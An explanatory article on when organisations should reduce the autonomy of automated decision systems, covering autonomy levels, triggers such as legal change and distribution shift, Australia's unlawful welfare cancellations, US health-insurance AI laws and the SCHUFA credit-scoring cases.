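# When to reduce the autonomy of automated decision systems: changes in the law, unfamiliar inputs and falling performance

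## What does it mean to pull back an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or in effect settles, about a person, a payment or a case without a person judging that case. Banks grant and refuse credit this way, insurers pay claims, public agencies start and stop benefits, and some health services have begun to let software read scans or renew prescriptions. Each organisation has chosen how much its software may do on its own, and can change that choice. Pulling back a system means deliberately reducing its authority, so that people must act in cases the software used to settle. An organisation may have to do this because the law has changed, because the system is receiving material its builders did not plan for, or because its measured performance has fallen and stayed down.

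### What counts as an automated decision

Most automated processes involve a person somewhere, so the difficulty is deciding when that involvement matters. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, applies the test of whether human involvement is "meaningful". A reviewer has to look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, weigh the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

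Many organisations fail this test without noticing. When the ICO looked at recruitment software, most employers said their tools only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every application, but in practice reads the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates therefore get a human decision, but the ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

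California's rules have much the same effect. The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

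The British guidance uses "automated decision" more narrowly than everyday speech does, in two ways. The legal provisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a benefit award, a refusal of online credit or a freeze on a bank account. The ICO also excludes the mechanical application of a simple rule. For example, a payment terminal that rejects cards the shop has chosen not to accept is carrying out the shopkeeper's decision. This second exclusion matters little for deciding when to pull back, because a change in the law can make a fixed rule unlawful overnight, just as it can a statistical model, and the rule will keep producing the same answer.

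### Four levels of autonomy

A system's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must act. Four levels cover most administrative work:

1. Suggest. The software flags or scores a case and a person decides it. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the HR manager reviews the record before deciding whether to issue a warning.
2. Decide after approval. The software works out the whole decision, but nothing happens until someone agrees. A bank's system might draw up a loan offer that an underwriter has to sign.
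3. Decide with sample checks. Decisions take effect at once and people examine a fraction of them later. An employer's expenses system might pay staff immediately while an accountant reads one claim in twenty at the end of the month.
4. Decide alone. A bank's software raises a customer's credit limit in real time, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer complains.

A pilot in Utah shows a real system on its way up this ladder. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the company Doctronic may use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. For the first 250 patients a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they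 review 5–10% of renewals each month. The middle phase falls between the second and third levels, since people check everything but only after the fact. (Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described that phase as a 10% sample, which is a good deal looser than the agreement.)

At that point the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. When the system declined to renew and passed the case on, physicians thought it was overly cautious 31% of the time. The sample is small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

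In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Their main argument was the pilot's level of autonomy, since a licensed physician was already reviewing every renewal. That argument depends on how carefully the physicians review. They held back 9% of recommendations, which is at least some evidence that they were reading the cases and not approving them automatically.

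The difference between the second level and the third is important in British law. The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement, because some decisions are never checked. Utah's middle phase would not qualify either, because the physician looks at the case after the prescription has gone out. A system that drops from sample checks to approval therefore leaves the legal category of solely automated decisions, but only if the approval is more than a formality.

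*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of this kind back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. The levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks in several steps. The levels are named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They do not correspond exactly to the four above. At the approver level, the agent consults the user only in specified risky situations, so it has more freedom than it would if a person had to sign off every case. The scale also describes an agent and the user who gave it a task, whereas someone claiming on an insurance policy is not the user of the insurer's software.

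Their main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, carries over. In their running example, they keep the model, its tools and its surroundings fixed and vary only what the user has to do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. An organisation can therefore lower a system's autonomy quickly, without altering the model.

### Pulling back, retraining and switching off

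A pull-back can cover every case or a defined group. For example, a lender that finds its software misreads payslips from one payroll company can send those applications to underwriters and let the software keep handling the rest. The Utah pilot applies a similar rule in every phase. The system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. The fallback is whatever handles the cases after a pull-back. It may be human reviewers, an older model, a set of simple rules, or a halt.

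Retraining is a different remedy from reducing a system's autonomy, because it changes how the system decides and leaves its authority as it was. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, lists temporary deactivation and retraining as separate responses to an unexpected event and says that the choice depends on the cause. Retraining needs examples from the new conditions, and on the first day of a new disease or a new form there are none, so someone still has to decide that day's cases. Retraining also cannot satisfy a new law that requires a human to make the decision.

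Switching the system off goes further than most pull-backs, because the software then produces nothing. At the "suggest" or "approval" level, the system still makes recommendations, which people can compare with their own judgments. Utah's agreement rates come from such comparisons. A halfway option is to run the model silently, recording its output without showing it to the people making the decisions. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to do this before using a model in a new clinical setting. An organisation can also do it after a pull-back, to check the model's performance without swaying the reviewers.

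### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer's system reads documents from clinics and brokers and decides 2,000 claims a day. It refuses about 200 of them (10%). Staff audit 400 decisions a week and normally find 8 (2%) wrong. If the audited claims are typical, about 40 decisions a day are wrong.

This system works at the third level, where decisions take effect at once and people check a sample. To move all claims to the second level, the insurer would need people to approve 2,000 decisions a day. If it moved only refusals, they would have 200 a day to approve.

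The 2% figure includes both wrong payments, which cost the insurer money, and wrong refusals, which leave claimants with bills that their policies should have covered. If staff choose the 400 decisions for the audit at random, only about 40 will be refusals, so the audit will provide the least evidence about the mistakes that hurt claimants most.

### Three triggers

A trigger is an event or measurement that starts a pull-back or a review under a rule written in advance. The rule is set in advance because the people who run a system rarely want to slow it down, and without one they could still be arguing about whether a problem is serious enough to act on after the problem has ended.

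The first trigger is a change in law or official guidance. Suppose a new statute says that a qualified person must decide every refusal of a health claim. From the day it takes effect, the insurer's 200 daily automated refusals are unlawful, including the correct ones. The auditors will still find 2% wrong each week, because they check only whether the system applied the policy properly. No measure of accuracy can catch this, which is how an Australian system could go on cancelling job seekers' payments from April 2022 to July 2024 without the oversight that the law required (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, 2025).

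New laws usually take effect on a set date, so an organisation can plan for them. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, if a change in the law affects the enforceability of any provision, the state may require the parties to amend the agreement. If they cannot agree on new terms, the agreement ends as of the day the new law took effect, and so does Doctronic's permission to automate.

Unfamiliar input is harder to plan for. Suppose a chain of clinics adopts a new invoice layout, which accounts for 1% of the insurer's claims, and the system gets half of them wrong, or 10 of 20 claims a day. The weekly audit will contain only about 4 of the new invoices, of which 2 will be wrong. The auditors will find roughly 10 errors where they normally find 8, too small a rise to attract attention. A trigger for unfamiliar input therefore has to respond to the documents themselves, preferably before the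 system decides, as Utah's rule on conflicting information is meant to do.

A sustained fall in measured performance is the remaining trigger, and the most general one. It can reveal a fault that nobody foresaw and whose cause nobody yet knows, but only after a delay. If the insurer's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, it makes 40 additional wrong decisions every day while staff draw the sample, read the files and count the mistakes, which adds up to 400 after ten days. Pulling back at that point limits the harm but cannot undo it, so the insurer will also need to check its past decisions (a look-back review) and correct the wrong ones.

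This trigger also needs a performance threshold: a value of some metric, set in advance, beyond which the organisation must act. Utah's officials can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The agreement names several things to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but its list of benchmarks gives no figures for them. The officials are therefore free to use their judgment, and people may dispute whether performance is poor enough to act, which a written rule should have settled beforehand.

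### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it now receives. It underlies the second trigger, unfamiliar inputs, and often the third, falling performance. Finlayson and colleagues call it dataset shift, and use the term for cases where the mismatch makes the system perform worse. Separating the shift from the drop in performance is useful because many shifts do no harm.

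Write $x$ for the inputs to a decision and $y$ for the outcome the system is trying to predict. The data then follow a joint distribution that splits into two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first part, $P(x)$, describes how often each input occurs. The second, $P(y \mid x)$, describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. Either can change while the other stays the same.

When $P(x)$ changes, the system receives cases that were rare or absent in its training data. A city hospital that buys rural practices, for example, gets a different mix of patients. New equipment can have the same effect. Finlayson and colleagues mention a model for predicting hip fractures that turned out to rely on particular scanners and technicians. The change can also be purely clerical. A model trained on one edition of the international diagnosis codes may fail in a hospital that has moved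 to the next, and a routine update to a records system can redefine a variable the model depends on without anyone noticing.

When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the inputs may look the same, but the probabilities of the outcomes given those inputs are different. Heart-risk models began giving wrong probabilities once many patients were taking statins, because the same readings now went with a different risk. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, and the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts. Payment rules can also change $P(y \mid x)$. After they began to favour sepsis over other causes of death, documented sepsis diagnoses rose.

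Some changes do not fit neatly into one category. When hospitals adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage, the equipment changes, as it does with the scanners. The relation also changes, because a "detectable" result no longer means what it meant the week before.

The distinction matters because the two forms are detected in different ways. The insurer can spot a new invoice layout the morning it arrives by comparing incoming documents with old ones, without knowing whether any claim was decided correctly. But if clinics start using a familiar billing code for a treatment that the policy excludes, the invoices will look the same as last year's, and a check on the inputs will pass them all. The insurer will learn that it is paying the wrong claims only when someone finds out what treatment the patients actually had.

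## What happens when the law changes and the automated system does not?

The Australian system mentioned earlier kept cancelling job seekers' payments for more than two years after Parliament changed the conditions for doing so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published two reports on the case in 2025, and the government is still repairing the system.

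### From "must" to "may"

Australians who receive unemployment benefits usually have to meet conditions such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these "mutual obligations" through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of demerits and penalties that runs mostly on software. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. A second agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Outside organisations known as providers supervise most job seekers and report those who fail to meet their obligations.

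According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), penalties build up in stages. Someone who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the requirements are suitable, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it decides the person can meet the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment stops, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. The main payment is below the poverty line, so few people have savings to cover the gap.

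Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 left officials no choice at the third failure. If a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse, the head of the department (the Secretary), or an official acting for the Secretary, "must" impose the penalty. An amendment that took effect that day replaced "must" with "may", so an official could reject a person's excuse and still leave the payment unchanged. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

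Before the amendment, a cancellation went through these steps:

1. A provider reports a third failure by someone in the Penalty Zone.
2. An official at Services Australia investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
3. If there was an excuse, the official records it and the payment continues.
4. If there was none, the official records the failure, and the software immediately cancels the payment.

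Under the new wording, an official who rejected a person's excuse now also had to consider the person's circumstances and decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response. The software had no step for this decision and went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. The officials did not consider the question on their own initiative either.

In every one of these cases, a person judged only the excuse. That was enough under the old law, because the software then carried out the only result the Act allowed. After April 2022, the same software was in effect deciding a question that Parliament had left open, so its autonomy had increased although nobody had changed the code. An organisation that keeps a list of its systems and their autonomy levels therefore has to revise it when the law changes, as well as when the software does.

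In these cases, neither a person nor a program exercised the discretion. Automation itself was not the breach, because the Act allows the Secretary to use computer programs to make decisions. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. (Some outlets printed 9,642 because a footnote mark had run into the number.) The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16% in the provider-run service, and that about a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or trouble with reading and language. An official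 deciding whether to cancel a payment might well have taken such circumstances into account.

### How two agencies missed it

The government introduced the bill in May 2021, so the agencies had more than ten months to prepare before it took effect. DEWR's own staff had given the instructions for drafting it, but they believed the amendment would change nothing in practice. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the intention was to "better reflect existing practice", so it had planned no changes to its processes or software.

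The department's policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the process worked, including the automated part, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. According to DEWR, the lawyers had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions. Someone who knew both that the software cancelled payments automatically and that the law now required a choice would have seen the conflict, but it seems that nobody connected the two facts.

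In April 2021, Services Australia staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on this and other points "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, but it could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself about the earlier ones.

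The quality checks did not catch the problem later, because none of them compared the software with the Act. DEWR tested each new release against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code. Those rules had not changed, so a release could pass the tests and still fail to comply with the Act. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but its checkers assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

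The Ombudsman also criticised DEWR for not issuing a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy in digital employment services. The same 2022 Act required the Secretary to issue one. DEWR drafted a framework in 2022 and 2023 but postponed it to stay consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary. The framework might not have exposed the fault, and the Ombudsman claimed only that better-developed safeguards could have reduced the risk.

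The danger was already known by then. In July 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme, reported that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Advocacy groups had given similar warnings about the Targeted Compliance Framework since it began.

It would be safer for other organisations to start a review whenever anyone amends a provision that their software applies, however small the edit. If reviews started only when a new law's sponsors expected it to affect the software, there would have been none here, because the sponsors expected no change. Reviewing every such amendment requires a table linking each decision rule to its legal provision, which DEWR did not have.

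### How much legal doubt justifies a pause?

DEWR learned of the problem by chance in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising it on another matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. It received the final advice that September.

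The Commonwealth Ombudsman found it "unclear" whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. With the draft advice, the department knew enough from March 2024 to act without delay. By continuing, it made job seekers bear a risk that it could have borne itself.

According to the Ombudsman, DEWR said it had spent those months consulting advisers and working through the draft. The Ombudsman accepted that some events had slowed the work but found that weeks, and in one case several months, went by without real progress. DEWR's own accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile with these dates. In its response to the Ombudsman's second report, DEWR wrote that it "became concerned" in July 2024. In a November 2024 note to its published statistics, it gave the same month and added that it had stopped the cancellations immediately. It did not mention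 the earlier warning in either account.

The reasons to wait for firm legal advice were weak in this case. Lawyers often raise doubts that come to nothing, and officials who stop applying a law whenever someone questions it are putting their own judgment above Parliament's. But while a pause would have breached the duty to cancel payments under the old wording, the new wording contained no such duty. If the lawyers were right about the amendment, the department was therefore free to hold off.

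The agencies made 985 cancellations in about 27 months, or 36 a month. As a rough estimate, assuming a steady rate, a pause in mid-September 2023 would have prevented about 350 of them, and a pause in mid-March 2024 about 130. Waiting for the final advice would have added about 90 cancellations. If the doubt had turned out to be unfounded, the government would have paid each person four weeks of benefit that it could lawfully have withheld, which is about A$1,440 each, or some A$50,000 a month. This figure leaves out any loss of deterrence, but providers could still suspend payments and Services Australia could still reduce them.

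After the first warning, DEWR could also have continued the cancellations but required an official to consider each person's circumstances and approve each one before it took effect. With 36 cases a month, that would have meant fewer than two decisions per working day. This would have supplied the decision that the law required if the lawyers were right, and taken a little staff time if they were wrong. The software would have made this awkward, since officials would have had to delay recording a failure until they had decided what to do about it.

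The threshold for adding human approval can therefore be lower than for a complete stop. When a wrong decision could leave someone without money for food or rent, a credible doubt from a qualified lawyer seems reason enough to require a person's approval for each case. Draft advice that the decisions are probably unlawful is reason enough to stop them. An organisation could also decide in advance to stop the decisions if nobody has resolved the doubt within, say, four weeks, which is less time than DEWR took to ask for advice.

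The department later acted much faster. In September 2024 it found a fault in another kind of cancellation and paused those cancellations the same month. In March 2025 it paused two more kinds of penalty while legal and technical reviews were still under way.

### A pause that did not hold

The September 2024 fault concerned section 42AM. Under this section, a job seeker who fails to meet an obligation and then loses touch with the service has four weeks to "reconnect" before the payment ends. The four weeks should begin when the person receives notice of the requirement to reconnect. The software counted from the notice of the original failure, so people had two days less than they should have. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024.

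Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which DEWR commissioned, reports that another 45 people still lost their payments after the September pause. These cancellations are separate from the 964 cases under section 42AF(2). DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Its staff found the problem themselves, but only after people had lost their payments. At the time, DEWR had no adequate control to stop the software from acting against a decision the department had already made.

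DEWR was also slow to tell people about the pauses. It made no public announcement in July 2024, and its staff did not brief the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman found from a sample letter that in February 2025 Services Australia was still warning job seekers that their payments might end if they missed another obligation. DEWR did not update its guidelines for providers until June 2025. Because of these delays, people who had lost payments did not know they had grounds to object, and the longer they waited, the harder it became to remember what had happened and find the documents to prove it.

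### Software that worked as designed

Deloitte found that the software carried out its instructions reliably, but the instructions themselves were flawed. The reviewers found no sign that programmers had ever built in a way for officials to exercise discretion, or that anyone had later switched one off. They also could not trace the department's business rules back to the Act.

They reached a similar conclusion about three incidents, affecting 1,326 people, that DEWR had described as IT defects. Two came from the designers' misunderstanding of the policy rather than from bugs, as the code did what they intended in 2018. The third, which affected 73 people, appeared when DEWR's technical staff tried to fix one of the other two. Deloitte pointed out that these findings were reassuring about the software's stability but not about its decisions.

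The incident with the repair also helps to explain why DEWR could not simply add the missing step. For years its programmers had written changes directly into the code instead of into the part of the system meant to hold the rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting instructions, with no record of how they fitted together. Deloitte warned that further changes to this code would probably cause more wrong decisions.

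Deloitte concluded in its review that it could give no assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the system's decisions. It did not carry out a formal audit or offer a legal opinion, and it relied largely on what DEWR told it. Still, it examined the system from a different angle than the Ombudsman did and found the same central fault.

### Who should get their money back?

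DEWR began writing to the 964 people in June 2025, eleven months after the pause. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had applied the discretion lawfully. It argued that the government's compensation scheme covers actual losses, so it had to look at each case separately.

DEWR says it found enough in its records to recommend compensation for 603 people. It invited the other 361 to send more information, and 54 did. It then recommended compensation for 37 of those 54, and for 11 more people after checking its records again. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payments to 651 people, totalling A$936,124.80, and 604 of them had been paid. The average recommended payment was about A$1,440, or roughly four weeks of benefit.

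In the second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the mistake, yet job seekers had to find evidence from as long as three years earlier. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation, and the letter announcing compensation did not state the amount. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to invite people to describe all their losses, including stress, and to help them do so before it decided.

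DEWR's argument has some logic, since a person whose payment an official would have cancelled anyway has arguably lost nothing through the error. But it is hard to work out, years later, what an official would have done. The Act does not list the circumstances that count, and the files often omit them. In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that a job seeker was incapable of meeting their obligations were made because of newly disclosed information. A reviewer who has only the old file will miss facts of that kind. The low response to DEWR's invitation (54 people out of 361) is therefore weak evidence of how many of the others had a good case.

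The results also undermine DEWR's belief in 2021 that the amendment would leave existing practice unchanged. The department itself estimated that about two thirds of these people would have kept their payments if someone had exercised the discretion.

The group may be much larger. The Ombudsman noted concerns about section 42AM and cited, without endorsing, a September 2025 analysis in *The Guardian* which estimated that more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. DEWR has since widened its compensation process, and in October 2026 it began sending invitations in batches to the people most likely to qualify. DEWR says they can claim for financial and non-financial losses, and that people without an invitation can also apply. This partly does what the Ombudsman asked for, although affected people still have to make the claim themselves.

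### The staged return

In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (August 2025), the Secretary accepted all the recommendations and promised not to resume reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process complied with the law. This was a stricter test than the one for pausing, which required only doubt about whether the process was lawful.

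The pause did not cover payment suspensions, which stop the money temporarily, and providers went on imposing them. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare organisation whose complaint had helped to prompt the investigation, counted a million suspensions in a year. ACOSS (2025) called the lack of strong independent oversight "unacceptable". In December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

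In June 2026 Shepparton News reported that the department's current Secretary, Simon Duggan, had told a Senate committee that the repairs needed more time. On 4 August Duggan announced a return in stages in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing suitable work would resume on 26 October. Both depended on the results of system tests and other checks, changes to the software, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards.

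The Australian Greens objected the next day. They complained that DEWR had announced the plan "quietly", and the title of their *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) sums up their view of the penalties. They object to the framework itself as well as to its faults, so testing could not fully answer their objection.

Duggan confirmed the restart on 19 October in *Decision to resume some paused elements of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a statement listed among the announcements in DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Both elements resumed a week later. Resuming these elements first makes some sense, because programmers can correct a miscounted deadline, whereas the unlawful cancellations under section 42AF(2) came from the lack of a human decision. It also carries some risk, because cancellations for failing to reconnect are the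 kind that DEWR's pause failed to stop in 2024. If the *Guardian* analysis is even roughly right, they affect far more people than the cancellations that started the investigation.

The Digital Protections Framework was still unfinished when the two elements resumed, four and a half years after Parliament required it. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was considering the responses in late October.

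Section 42AF(2) is one of the provisions still on hold. Duggan expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once the department has arranged for officials to take part in key decisions and exercise discretion where the law requires it. Those officials will depend heavily on what providers tell them about each job seeker. The Commonwealth Ombudsman watched Services Australia's interviews and found that the background information from providers was often minimal and generic. The outcome depended most on how well job seekers could argue their own case and how much they were willing to tell a stranger.

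## Which new rules and guidance require automation to be reduced?

In Australia, changing one word in an Act gave officials a choice that the software had no step for. Some other rule changes allow only a person to issue a refusal. Others make a calculation count as a decision in its own right, or require an organisation to stop using a system that does not meet certain conditions by a set date. Changes that allow more automation also need checking, because they usually have exceptions.

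### Refusals that only a clinician can issue

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, limits how health insurers can use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Lack of medical necessity is a common reason for American insurers to refuse payment. According to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, AI tools cannot deny, delay or modify care on their own, and a licensed physician or another competent health professional must make the final decision on medical necessity. Earlier law already gave these decisions to licensed professionals, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 1120*, but the new Act made explicit that software cannot replace them.

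An insurer can still let software approve requests, so its system may run at two autonomy levels, approving requests alone but only suggesting refusals. The words "delay" and "modify" extend the restriction beyond refusals. If a doctor asks for twelve physiotherapy sessions and the software allows six, it has modified the request, even if the insurer's records show an approval.

Four states passed similar laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The American Medical Association reports that early versions of Arizona's bill focused on AI, but that the final one requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgment. That duty applies whether the insurer uses an old program with fixed rules or a new statistical model. A compliance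 team that searches new laws for "artificial intelligence" could miss Arizona's.

Seven more state laws followed in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Their requirements for the human reviewer differ. Washington's law, which took effect on 11 June, requires the reviewer to evaluate the specific clinical issues, according to the National Law Review. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Utah's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires refusals to rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment. Oklahoma's legislature advanced a looser proposal, which PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes as requiring human review but not necessarily independent judgment. Under such wording, a physician might be able to sign a list of refusals the software had drafted, much as the manager in the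 ICO's recruitment example rejected the red candidates.

Indiana's law, in force since 1 July 2026, concerns "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the clinic billed. RISE reports that insurers cannot downcode a claim based solely on AI without a health professional's review. Downcoded claims are still partly paid, so a control that checks only for refused claims would miss them.

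Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare as of May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). However, federal regulations do apply to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurers that cover older and disabled Americans at public expense. A physician or another suitable professional must review a medical-necessity refusal before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare added guidance on algorithms. Plans may use them to help make decisions but must consider the individual patient, so a predicted length of stay alone does not justify ending someone's care.

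### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private company, sells German lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had worked out her score, it cited trade secrecy and described its methods only in broad terms. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

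That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If only the lender made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

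The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It reasoned in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA's calculation is automated profiling.
3. The score affects people significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

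Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA produced it.

Nobody had changed any software, and the judgment interpreted a regulation that had applied since 2018, so there was no start date to prepare for. Other organisations can check for the same pattern by looking at applicants with low scores whose income and savings seem sound. If staff refuse nearly all of them, the score is probably determining the decision. Counting how often staff depart from the score is less useful, since a good score and a good underwriter should often agree.

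German courts have since disagreed about how much evidence a claimant needs. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes rulings against SCHUFA by regional courts in Leipzig, Bamberg and Bayreuth, with damages of €1,000 in Bamberg and €3,000 in Bayreuth. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score had determined the refusals unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg instead required specific proof in each case, which the claimants had not supplied. Applicants can rarely see how a bank reached its decision, so they will often lose if they have to prove that the score determined it. SCHUFA said it would appeal against the regional rulings.

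PayTechLaw warned lenders that using a low score as a "knock-out" could trigger Article 22. It advised them to record how much weight they gave the score and, if they wanted to avoid the Article, to show that other factors mattered. An underwriter who sees only the score cannot weigh other factors, so adding a human reviewer would not help much unless the reviewer also had more information.

Germany's parliament then created a legal exception, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which allows automated scoring on certain conditions. It takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). People can contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a person decide. Unlike Californian health insurers, lenders therefore do not need human approval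 for every refusal, but they do need enough trained staff to handle applicants' requests for human review.

Under the same section, nobody may create or use a score based on a person's age, sex, name or address, on payments into and out of their bank account, on their use of social networks, or on sensitive data such as health records. Bitkom (2026), a trade association for digital businesses, objected to the draft, saying that a complete ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of fraud prevention, but the ban stayed in the final text.

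The new law also affects a score that SCHUFA had only just introduced. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that in March 2026 the company replaced about 250 data attributes with 12 criteria, including the consumer's age. Two months later, the new law barred the use of age from November onwards. SCHUFA had planned to offer its old and new scores side by side until the end of 2028, and only about a quarter of the companies using its industry scores had switched by March. A lender that followed SCHUFA's timetable could therefore have missed the legal deadline by two years.

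Human approval would not solve this problem because the ban, as worded, applies to the score itself, whoever makes the final decision. The fallback therefore has to be a score without the barred inputs or a decision without a score. Changing scores also changes outcomes. According to SCHUFA's own figures, the March reform moves 9% of consumers to a better score class and 8% to a worse one.

Section 37a may not settle the matter either. The Court of Justice held that national exceptions must include suitable safeguards and comply with the rest of the GDPR, and a future claimant could argue that Section 37a does not meet these requirements.

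### Comply by a date or stop

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, governs how American federal agencies use AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president. The memorandum gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

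AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who is not on the development team must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback.

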